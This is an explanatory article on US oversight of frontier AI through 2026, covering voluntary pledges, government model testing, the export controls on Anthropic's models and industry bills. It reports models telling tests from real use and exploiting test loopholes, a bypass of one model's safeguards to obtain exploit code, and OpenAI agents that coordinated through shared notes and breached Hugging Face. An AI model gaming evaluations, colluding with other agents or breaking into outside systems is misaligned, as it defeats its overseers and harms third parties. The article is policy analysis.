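# Voluntary commitments and government encouragement in AI oversight

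## How AI oversight came to rest on voluntary action

AI oversight is the work of finding out what AI models can do and holding their makers responsible for the harm the models might cause. For the most capable models, much of this work depends on voluntary commitments, which are public promises that companies make about their conduct without being legally required to. Governments have mostly encouraged these promises and added inducements such as published guidance, subsidies and joint testing programs. This is most true of the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

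### What evaluators test, and what only the developer knows

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can perform a wide variety of tasks, with capabilities at or near the highest reached so far. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, uses the term this way. ChatGPT and Claude run on models of this kind. Because the definition is relative, a model that was at the frontier in 2024 is unremarkable at the end of 2026. A rule for frontier models therefore needs a measurable criterion. A draft federal bill from June 2026 used revenue as one criterion. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the binding duties would have applied to companies with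 more than $500 million in annual revenue that had trained the most powerful models.

An evaluation is a structured test of whether a model can do something dangerous and whether its safeguards hold when somebody tries to get around them. Evaluators give the model tasks and record what it does. To test for hacking ability, they might see if it can break into a practice network with a known flaw. For biology, they might compare how far novices get with and without the model's help, a difference known in the field as uplift. The US government's center for this work is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The center has changed its name twice and is best known as CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center says it focuses on "demonstrable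 risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

Safeguards can hide a model's dangerous abilities during a test, because a model that refuses to help with a weapon doesn't reveal whether it could have helped. Developers therefore frequently give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

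Testing before public release, or pre-deployment evaluation, matters because the company can still hold the model back or add protections. Bengio and colleagues recount that several companies released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests had not ruled out that the models would help a novice develop a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues also warn that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed.

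Outside evaluators also have much less information and access than the developer. The company has the training data, training records, its own test results and usage logs, and it often has the model for months before anyone else sees it. Without a special arrangement, outsiders can only use the released product and read what the company chooses to publish. Frontier companies still do much of their own safety testing, which, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, can make the developer the main assessor of its own model.

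The gap is widest where a company uses an unreleased model internally, which Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, describes as a blind spot in many governance proposals. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI's security researchers told a conference audience in detail how the company's AI agents had come to breach Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They traced the incident to early May, when agents in a security test of an unreleased model were struggling with their tasks and began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a kind of message board where agents shared partial exploits and handed work to each other. All of this happened inside OpenAI's own systems, and people outside learned the details from the company about three months later.

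A government needs the developer's knowledge to write a sensible rule, but the developer has an interest in how that knowledge is presented. Bengio and colleagues describe a related "evidence dilemma", in which models improve quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly, so acting early can entrench measures that do not work and waiting can leave society exposed. Voluntary arrangements appeal to officials in that position because they provide some information now, though perhaps not enough, and postpone the decision about legislation.

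### From pledge to statute

Six kinds of instrument are in use, listed here from least to most legally binding on companies, with an example of each.

- Public pledge: in July 2023 seven companies promised to test the security of their AI systems before releasing them, one of several promises listed in Crowell & Moring's *Private Sector Helps Lead the Way* (2023), a law firm's note to clients.
- Company safety framework, a firm's own published policy on which model abilities trigger which safeguards: twelve companies published or updated one in 2025.
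- Signed testing agreement: since May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, have had agreements under which CAISI tests their models before release.
- Government guidance: NIST is taking public comments until February 22, 2027 on a draft document about how to evaluate uplift.
- Code of practice tied to a law: the European Union's code for general-purpose AI is optional, but a developer that follows it can use it to show that it meets its duties under the EU's AI Act.
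- Statute with penalties: under a 2025 California law, a large frontier developer that breaks its own published safety framework risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

This ranking is by legal force, which may not match practical effect. A pledge that reporters and rivals watch closely may change behaviour more than guidance that few engineers read. A signed agreement can also bind a company less than it appears to. Under the CAISI agreements, the government gets access to the model and its findings inform what NIST calls "voluntary product improvements", so the company decides what to do about a bad result.

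Voluntary commitments can become binding over time. Safety frameworks began as documents that a few companies wrote for themselves, became the subject of an international pledge in 2024, and are now a legal requirement for large developers in California.

### Timeline

- July 21, 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security and public reporting.
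- November 2023: the Commerce Department announced a US AI Safety Institute, the body that later became CAISI.
- May 2024: at an international summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks.
- August 2024: OpenAI and Anthropic signed the institute's first testing agreements with developers.
- June 3, 2025: Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a name from which, as MeriTalk noted, the word "safety" is missing.
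- May 5, 2026: CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which together with renegotiated deals with OpenAI and Anthropic brought the number of developers to five.
- June 2, 2026: President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government early access to their most capable models.
- September 29, 2026: Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside audits.
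- By October 12, 2026: CAISI had become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after an order of September 29 told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever the law allowed.
- December 3, 2026: officials and the six companies set the accord's first deadlines, among them December 31, 2026 for hiring an external auditor and January 31, 2027 for having minimum internal standards in place.

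Different companies take part in each voluntary arrangement. Microsoft has a testing agreement, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the September meeting at the White House, but Microsoft is not among the signatories listed in Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Meta signed the accord but was not one of the five developers with testing agreements in May. Amazon made the 2023 commitments but did not sign the 2026 accord. Companies are free to choose which arrangements they join, so a government that relies on these arrangements covers only the companies that opt in.

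The December dates are a little less firm than they first appear. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) called them firm deadlines. In the White House statement, as quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agree to the auditor deadline but only "will aim to" have a board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance. The accord has no legal weight. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reported the day after Trump's remark that he had called it "morally binding".

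### Why the promises did not become law

In 2023 the Biden administration presented the pledges as a first step, and said it was drafting an executive order and would pursue legislation. Congress never passed the legislation. The order, issued that October, imposed testing and reporting requirements on AI developers, and Trump revoked it in January 2025. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* treats this sequence as the start of a lighter approach.

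In early May 2026, a day before CAISI announced its new agreements, reports appeared that the Trump administration was considering a mandatory review of AI models before release, although Trump had come to office promising less regulation. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* connects the idea to worry about Anthropic's Mythos model. But the order Trump signed four weeks later, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), specifies that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance. The September accord then included a line that "it may make sense to codify" its steps over time, which Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, read as an opening to future regulation. Two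 administrations with little else in common on AI policy have now collected promises from companies and mentioned law as a possible later step.

### Where the rules bind

Some places have binding rules. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, with further duties for the most capable models. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier safety laws. In practice, these laws affect developers' practices well beyond their borders, since the large developers sell in all of these places and few would want to run separate safety processes for California and Texas.

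As of December 5, 2026, the United States has no federal statute on frontier AI. The closest is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, developed together. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, September 2026), the bill would require frontier developers to publish information about their models, write plans for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent review. It would also preempt the three states' frontier laws, meaning that federal law would override them.

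By December 1 the partnership was under strain. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws, and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Democrats won both chambers in November and take over in January. If the bill has not passed by then, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced in the new Congress, probably in a stricter form.

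CAISI, the US government body that tests companies' AI models, still lacked permanent legal standing in May 2026. Draft legislation from June would have written it into law, with $300 million over three years, but has not passed. Companies take part in its testing by choice, and the administration in office can decide whether to keep CAISI.

The pressure for outside testing has come partly from the AI industry itself, although companies do not usually ask for inspectors. Eastland reported that AI companies had been calling for independent assessors while Trump's officials still distrusted the groups best placed to do the work. This history raises two questions. Why would a company want the government to be able to test its models, yet prefer that its own participation stay optional? And if officials offer guidance, money, access and praise but never give an order, how much can they get from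 a company that it would not have done anyway?

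## When a commitment is really voluntary

It is hard to establish whether a company joined an arrangement by choice. A firm may sign a pledge because officials convinced it, because they offered something in return, or because it was afraid to refuse, and the signature doesn't show which. Critics raised this problem about the 2023 pledges almost at once. *Artificial Intelligence Meets Artificial Regulation*, written by Furchtgott-Roth and Arner for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, called the agreement "anything but voluntary", arguing that the White House had planned and coordinated it and may have threatened companies that held back. The paper gave no example of a threat, though, and organising an agreement is not in itself coercion.

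### Three tests

A commitment is voluntary to the extent that the company can decline it, can withdraw from it later, and pays little for refusing.

A company's ability to decline a commitment depends mostly on whether a statute, regulation or order penalizes refusal.

Withdrawal needs its own test because a company can make a promise freely and still find it hard to leave. In 2023 an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, told the Washington Post that a company that departed from the White House pledge might be committing a deceptive practice under existing law. Furchtgott-Roth and Arner doubted that a court would let the FTC enforce an agreement to which it was not a party, but even a lawsuit that might fail gives a company a reason to hesitate before withdrawing.

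The harm to a company from refusing a request is the difference between how it fares after saying no and how it would have fared if nobody had asked. Suppose officials ask a developer to let them test its next model for 30 days before release. That request can be any of four things, depending on what happens if the developer refuses.

- Persuasion: officials explain why testing would help, and a company that says no carries on as before.
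- Reward: companies that agree get something extra, such as a say in the rules, and a company that says no goes without it.
- Threat: a company that says no ends up worse off than if officials had never written, for example because they then restrict its sales.
- Command: the law requires the test, and a company that says no faces penalties.

Whether a government incentive works as a reward or a threat depends on the company's starting point. The prospect of government contracts is a reward for a startup that has none, but a company that already depends on them can be threatened with their loss. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes an example from outside AI, the Trump administration's Compact for Higher Education, which offered universities privileged access to federal funding if they accepted new obligations. Universities were formally free to refuse, but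 the government also controlled their grants and their students' visas, and it used explicit and implicit threats.

A threat can work even if nobody states it. A company that has watched a competitor suffer can see the risk for itself. Outsiders then have to infer its motives from the timing of events and from executives' remarks, and most of the evidence from the summer of 2026 is of this kind.

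### The cancelled ceremony

On May 20, 2026, the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch President Trump sign an order on AI and cybersecurity the next afternoon. It canceled the event about three hours before the start, when some of the executives were already in the air. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), an article by two law professors on the website Lawfare, describes a call that morning to Trump from David Sacks, his former AI adviser. Sacks reportedly passed on a worry from parts of the industry that a "voluntary" review could become licensing in practice, slow American companies down and give China the lead.

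The draft order did not compel companies to take part. Its opponents predicted that a request companies could decline in 2026 would become one they could not decline later. Frazier and Rozenshtein granted that this can happen. They also granted that the 90-day review window would put participating labs at a real disadvantage by making them release later than labs that declined, and that a secret benchmark would let officials favor particular companies. They still thought the order was about as mild as a serious response could be.

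### The order of June 2

Twelve days later Trump signed a version that cut the window to 30 days. The White House text directs the head of the National Security Agency to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified process for measuring hacking ability. It also directs agencies to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under that framework, a developer could ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early.

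The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, as Just Security noted, although press accounts often describe them as 30 days before public release. The order doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long the partners-only stage may last, so a model could in principle stay in that stage indefinitely.

On paper the order does well on all three tests. It contains no penalty for a developer that declines or drops out. It cites no statute that could support a penalty, and Just Security argued that courts would quickly block a permit system that lacked a statutory basis. The inducements are rewards. AI developers get a role in writing the rules, for which the order names no other outside group, and the leading firms get government backing for their market position.

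The disclaimer of licensing begins "Nothing in this section", so it covers only what the frontier-model section creates. A later section preserves the powers agencies already hold under other laws. The government had therefore promised not to read a licensing scheme into the order, but it had not promised to stay out of model releases, and ten days later it used one of those other laws.

### Export controls on Mythos and Fable

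On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Anthropic describes that model as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. It released Fable for general use with heavy safeguards, and gave Mythos, which had fewer, only to selected organisations for defensive security work.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, it needed a license to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

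Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick relied on. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce tell a company it needs a license where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce sends these notices, known as "is-informed" letters, fairly regularly. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, they normally concern chips and chipmaking equipment bound for particular customers in China.

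Applying the power to a chatbot was new. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export as long as no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access, and Mayer Brown notes that this suggests lawmakers thought it had none. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive struck down.

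The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the information to officials, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*.

What the report proved is in dispute. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. A senior official said in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that Anthropic had been unwilling to address the problem and had lost the government's trust. Anthropic's tests address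 how dangerous the bypass was, but not whether the company dismissed officials' concerns.

On June 26 Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners from the license requirement for Mythos. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then it had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refused more harmless coding requests. Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, which is part of the department that had imposed the controls, tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that the June letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

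By the definitions above, the letter was a command, and Anthropic obeyed it while disagreeing in public. The promises Anthropic made on the day the controls ended are harder to classify. It committed to giving the government wider early access to its models and their safeguards, sending staff to work alongside government evaluators, reporting serious bypasses quickly and setting aside computing power for government testing. It presented these commitments as building on nearly two years of cooperation, and it might have offered many of them anyway. But *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to cooperate on protocols for current and future models and to report malicious activity, and that Commerce could reimpose the controls if the company fell short. Anthropic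 therefore cannot freely drop these promises, even if it was glad to make them.

Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that before the launch it had also spent weeks with the US government, Britain's AI testing institute and private groups trying to break Fable's safeguards. This voluntary testing did not protect Fable from a recall three days after its release. Other developers now have less reason to hope that volunteering a model for testing will protect it from later intervention, but they also have a new reason not to look uncooperative.

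### GPT-5.6 and the polite request

Before the controls on Anthropic had ended, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview with about 20 companies on June 26. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the participants, but OpenAI said only that it had shared their names.

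No law required OpenAI to accept the limits, so it could have refused, but we can only infer what would have happened if it had. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model". In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI says it accepted the limits because it believed this was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". This wording suggests that it expected a slower release if it refused, and two weeks earlier it had seen Anthropic's newest products disappear overnight.

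But a source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's shutdown, and that officials stepped in because the new model had "Mythos-like" abilities. OpenAI also had its own safety reason for going slowly. GPT-5.6 had not crossed the company's highest threshold for cyber risk, but OpenAI thought its tests could not capture every way people might misuse the model. Fear of the government probably played some part in the decision, though nobody outside the company can say how much.

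### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline, but the White House declined to publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The thresholds and benchmarks were classified, although the framework itself was not. At a meeting on August 4, officials went through the final text with selected companies but did not let them scan or photograph it, so those companies have had to rely largely on memory.

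The known details come from people in the meetings, who told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers closed models, whose developers don't release the underlying files, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, which anyone can download and run. During the 30-day government review, the company would limit its own employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who used it.

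By September companies still did not know how to start the process or who in government would examine their models. One participant quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (September 9, 2026) summarised the definition of a covered model as the government telling industry "you know what I mean".

Secrecy makes the three tests hard to apply, because a company needs to know what it is declining. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported a worry in the industry that firms left out of the briefings would stay out because they knew too little about the terms. The invited companies know roughly what officials want, but they have no published text to point to if officials ask for more.

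### Is this licensing?

Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these events add up to a licensing regime without the name. The Center is a liberal think tank, and the author is its vice president for technology policy, Adam Conner. Conner accepts that no single step amounts to licensing and rests the case on the combination:

1. The government sets the standards for the most capable models, in secret.
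2. It decides who gets those models early.
3. It decides when the public gets them. Anthropic needed Commerce to lift the controls, and on July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch of GPT-5.6.
4. The action against Anthropic is an implicit threat to every other developer, so saying no is not a real option.
5. A system in which the government sets standards, controls access and times releases, and which companies dare not refuse, is the functional equivalent of licensing.

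The second and third premises fit what happened in June and July, at least for three models. The evidence does not fully support the first. The classified threshold determines which models the framework covers, and the order sets no standard that a model must meet before its developer may release it.

Most of the disagreement is about the fourth. Conner has no example of a company that refused a request under the framework and suffered for it. The June 12 controls followed a specific report of a safety failure, so another developer could see them as a response to that failure and conclude that it had little to fear from declining a test. Conner responds that the administration had been fighting Anthropic since February over a military contract and had tried to designate the company a supply chain risk. If that history influenced the decision, the consequences of refusing depend on whether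 officials like the company, which is worse for a developer than a uniform rule.

Defenders of the administration can point to the order's disclaimer. It applies to only one section and does not limit Commerce's other powers, so the export controls do not legally contradict it, although Conner calls them a stark contradiction. But a developer deciding whether to cooperate cares about everything the government might do to it, so such a narrow disclaimer offers little reassurance.

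The national security case for acting in June doesn't depend on the framework. Fable was Mythos with added safeguards, and Anthropic had released it to a vast public. If the Amazon technique had unlocked Mythos's full abilities, anyone, including the foreign military intelligence services that Lutnick named in the letter, could have used them to find and exploit unknown flaws. Officials had no statute written for recalling an AI model, and a weekend was a long time to wait. Mayer Brown, which doubts much of the legal reasoning, accepts that the public record gave the fear of diversion some factual basis. Conner also allows that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. These concerns justify a fast, temporary stop better than they justify an order covering every foreign national, or one whose reasons the government did not publish.

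Frazier and Rozenshtein had in effect answered Conner in May, before these events, when the order looked dead. They argued that abandoning a formal voluntary process would not keep the government out of model releases. Officials would still get access through back channels, on terms they set case by case, and when a dangerous model appeared, the country would get "whatever a White House under immense political pressure can cook up". Much of this happened in June, when the order existed without its framework. Within a few weeks, one company received a directive and another a request, and both spent their time negotiating with Lutnick's department.

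Both sides object to officials deciding releases one at a time without stable rules. They disagree about whether a voluntary process fixes that problem or hides it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the August framework was still unpublished as of September 10. This makes the framework a poor test of the Lawfare argument, because rules that outsiders cannot read do little to make officials predictable.

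Openly mandatory review could give companies more certainty than this. Anthropic said on the night of the recall that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process set in statute. The American AI Security Act, introduced on November 10, would come close to that. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA their covered models before release, and could generally deploy them only after carrying out its recommendations. The review would last 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead with the release, a protection OpenAI did not have in June.

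## Why AI companies ask governments to build testing capacity

Anthropic's call on the night of the recall for a review process set in statute was not its first request of the kind. In June 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI published plans for federal legislation that would give Washington far more ability to test models than it had. AI companies have scattered their reasons for wanting this over testimony, essays and policy papers, but the reasons add up to one argument:

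1. Governments know things that companies don't, such as classified information about who is trying to build weapons and how.
2. People believe an outsider's verdict on a model when they would not believe its developer's.
3. One careless company can harm the public and discredit the whole industry.
4. Officials who write rules before they understand the technology will write bad rules.
5. So governments should first build the capacity to test, and companies should meanwhile give them access voluntarily.

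The point about careless companies counts against the conclusion, since those companies are the most likely to decline a voluntary test. By the end of 2026 both companies wanted mandatory testing, but disagreed about when it should start and whether a bad result should stop a release.

### Requests from 2023 to 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, testified to a Senate committee four days after the White House pledges of July 2023. Amodei (2023) defended Anthropic's decision to build powerful models by arguing that the best remedies for AI's risks often need powerful AI. He also asked for regulatory control over model development, a testing and auditing regime, and money for research on measurement, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. In November 2024, after the US and British institutes had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, he told a government summit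 that testing absolutely had to become mandatory, but that its designers needed to be careful, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Mandatory Safety Tests Needed for AI Models* (2024).

OpenAI at first favored less regulation. In March 2025, when the White House was collecting ideas for its AI Action Plan, OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership between the federal government and AI companies, and relief from state AI laws.

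By June 2, 2026, the day Trump signed his order on frontier models, OpenAI had come to support mandatory government testing. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that Congress first make CAISI permanent and fund it, with faster hiring, classified computers and data from the national security agencies. Once CAISI had enough expertise, developers would have to submit their most capable models for evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a model. Developers would have to publish the findings and their response, and could release on schedule if CAISI ran late.

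Anthropic published its *Advanced AI Framework* eight days later, two days before the Commerce letter that led it to switch off Fable and Mythos. Anthropic (2026) wanted obligations to start sooner. Within six months of a law's enactment, each large developer would have to engage an independent evaluator to publish a review of the developer's risk report. The framework also offers lawmakers several ways to let the government block a dangerous model.

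In October Anthropic turned these ideas into a draft bill and gave it privately to a few congressional offices. Politico obtained the text, and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported its main terms.

| | OpenAI, June 2026 | Anthropic, June 2026 | Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | CAISI, once it has the capacity | Independent evaluators, with government testers possibly taking over later | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department and whom the companies may pay |
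| Power to stop a model | None | Several options, including fines, bans on deployment and court orders | A federal judge could act at Commerce's request, if the model poses an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries |
| State laws | Federal law overrides state laws on the same risks | Federal law overrides them only if it is at least as strong, and then narrowly | Federal law overrides state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports |

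In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) named five elements for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI systems that improve AI, and a link between the pace of development and progress on safety. Other industry leaders spoke up within days, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios story. OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wanted shared limits on how far AI may outstrip humans. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact on human control, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said there was "no path forward without regulation". These were statements of principle. Amodei's proposal had more detail and more explicit limits than anything from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or xAI,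 as Common Dreams noted.

### Classified knowledge and public trust

In its blueprint, OpenAI says no company can replicate a government's classified intelligence, expertise in defending against biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, secure computers and ties to foreign governments. The intelligence and expertise help in interpreting tests. A developer can measure whether its model helps novices follow a laboratory procedure and still not know which step has held back actual weapons programs, which an official who reads the intelligence might know.

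The government's advantage does not extend to every risk. Of the four risks in Anthropic's framework, intelligence agencies know a great deal about biological weapons and hacking. But companies hold most of the knowledge about the other two, loss of control over AI systems and the automation of AI research, and OpenAI concedes that policymakers have no reliable way to measure progress toward AI that improves itself. For these two risks, the case for government testers has to rest instead on CAISI's access to models from several competing developers, which lets it make comparisons that none of the developers can.

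Officials could instead brief company staff who hold security clearances and let them do the testing. That would be quicker than building an institution, but each company would still be judging its own model.

Few people would take an AI company's word about its own models, as Dario Amodei admitted in August 2026. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, quotes him saying people worry that companies or governments are "cooking up some new way to screw them over". An outside verdict has commercial value for a company that people distrust. *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, from Malone News, a newsletter hostile to AI regulation, gives a historical parallel. In 1891 Congress set up federal meat inspection after European countries restricted American meat on sanitary grounds. The big Chicago packers supported inspection because it got them back into European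 markets, and in 1906 they fought successfully to keep the Treasury paying for the inspectors.

Amodei's remark also raises a difficulty for his own side, since the public he describes distrusts governments too. An official verdict could also reassure people without informing them. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. They warn, as Common Dreams reports, that companies could "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". The problem is worse when a verdict draws on classified information, as only a government's can, because outsiders cannot check it.

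A company can also choose which findings the public hears about. Anthropic itself told the public in the summer of 2026 that CAISI had found Fable's safeguards extraordinarily strong. It is unclear whether the company would have announced a bad result.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed ways to address selective publicity about test results. OpenAI would require developers to disclose what CAISI found. Anthropic would let evaluators publish nearly anything, including complaints about how the company treated them, except confidential information. Neither proposal helps if the tests miss the danger.

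Government testers would also avoid some conflicts of interest. The American Conservative objects that METR, a nonprofit evaluator that Amodei favors, gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. CAISI has no such ties, but it belongs to the department that imposed the June controls, so a developer might reasonably wonder whether the department's testers and regulators talk to each other.

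### Careless companies and small ones

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, other developers had a concrete example of harm from a competitor's mistake. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

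Voluntary testing gives little protection here. Amodei accepts this, and by November he was asking for a mandate. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report on his second essay, gives his reason, which is that even one company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public.

Critics see self-interest in these requests, because rules that restrain careless rivals also restrain careful ones, and the largest companies can best afford to comply. David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning an industry bends public rules to its own benefit. Sacks argues that audits and assessments are fixed costs, which a big lab can spread over a single family of models but companies making many small custom models cannot. amuse on X's *National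 AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* warns that if only a handful of organisations qualify as auditors and each appointment takes months, the wait could effectively ban new companies even without a rule against them.

The companies' main reply is that small firms would be exempt. Anthropic's framework applies only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Fortune (2026) reported that when a critic accused Amodei in August of wanting rules that only Anthropic could easily meet, the company denied that he had said anything like that.

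But exempting small firms weakens the original argument, because a small firm can be careless too. Safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. Anthropic expects that the computing power needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and suggests that lawmakers may later want a threshold based on what a model can do. Such a threshold would cover more of the dangerous models, but also companies that cannot easily pay.

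Public testing could ease this problem, which is perhaps the best economic argument for building it. A small developer pays far less if CAISI does the testing at public expense than if it has to hire licensed auditors. The packers' victory in 1906 helped large companies, but a small slaughterhouse would also have preferred an inspector paid by the Treasury.

### How long capacity can come first

The case for waiting was strongest in the early years. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the essay that accompanied the June framework, Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected serious risks but could not say what form they would take or how best to test for them. He cites the company's own safety policy as a warning that a fixed list of requirements can lead a developer to spend 95% of its compliance effort on those that matter very little, while the list omits some of the biggest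 risks. A statute is much harder to amend than a company's policy. Lawfare has made a similar point about state and federal bills whose definitions of AI may not fit later models.

OpenAI's blueprint would make evaluation mandatory once CAISI has "sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity", but it sets no date and does not say who would decide that CAISI was ready. Congress controls CAISI's funding, and too little of it could keep the requirement from ever taking effect. Even if it did, developers could release their models if CAISI missed its deadlines. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, concluded in a June critique of the blueprint that most of what the system needed to work did not yet exist, and that much of the work of building it would fall to policymakers rather than OpenAI.

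OpenAI can fairly reply that requiring tests before testers are available would either delay every release or produce meaningless approvals. Delay is Sacks's main complaint, and he compares government testing to the queue for a driving licence. In Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan article, he predicts that models would wait in line for testing and that China would win as a result. A firm deadline would address much of this concern.

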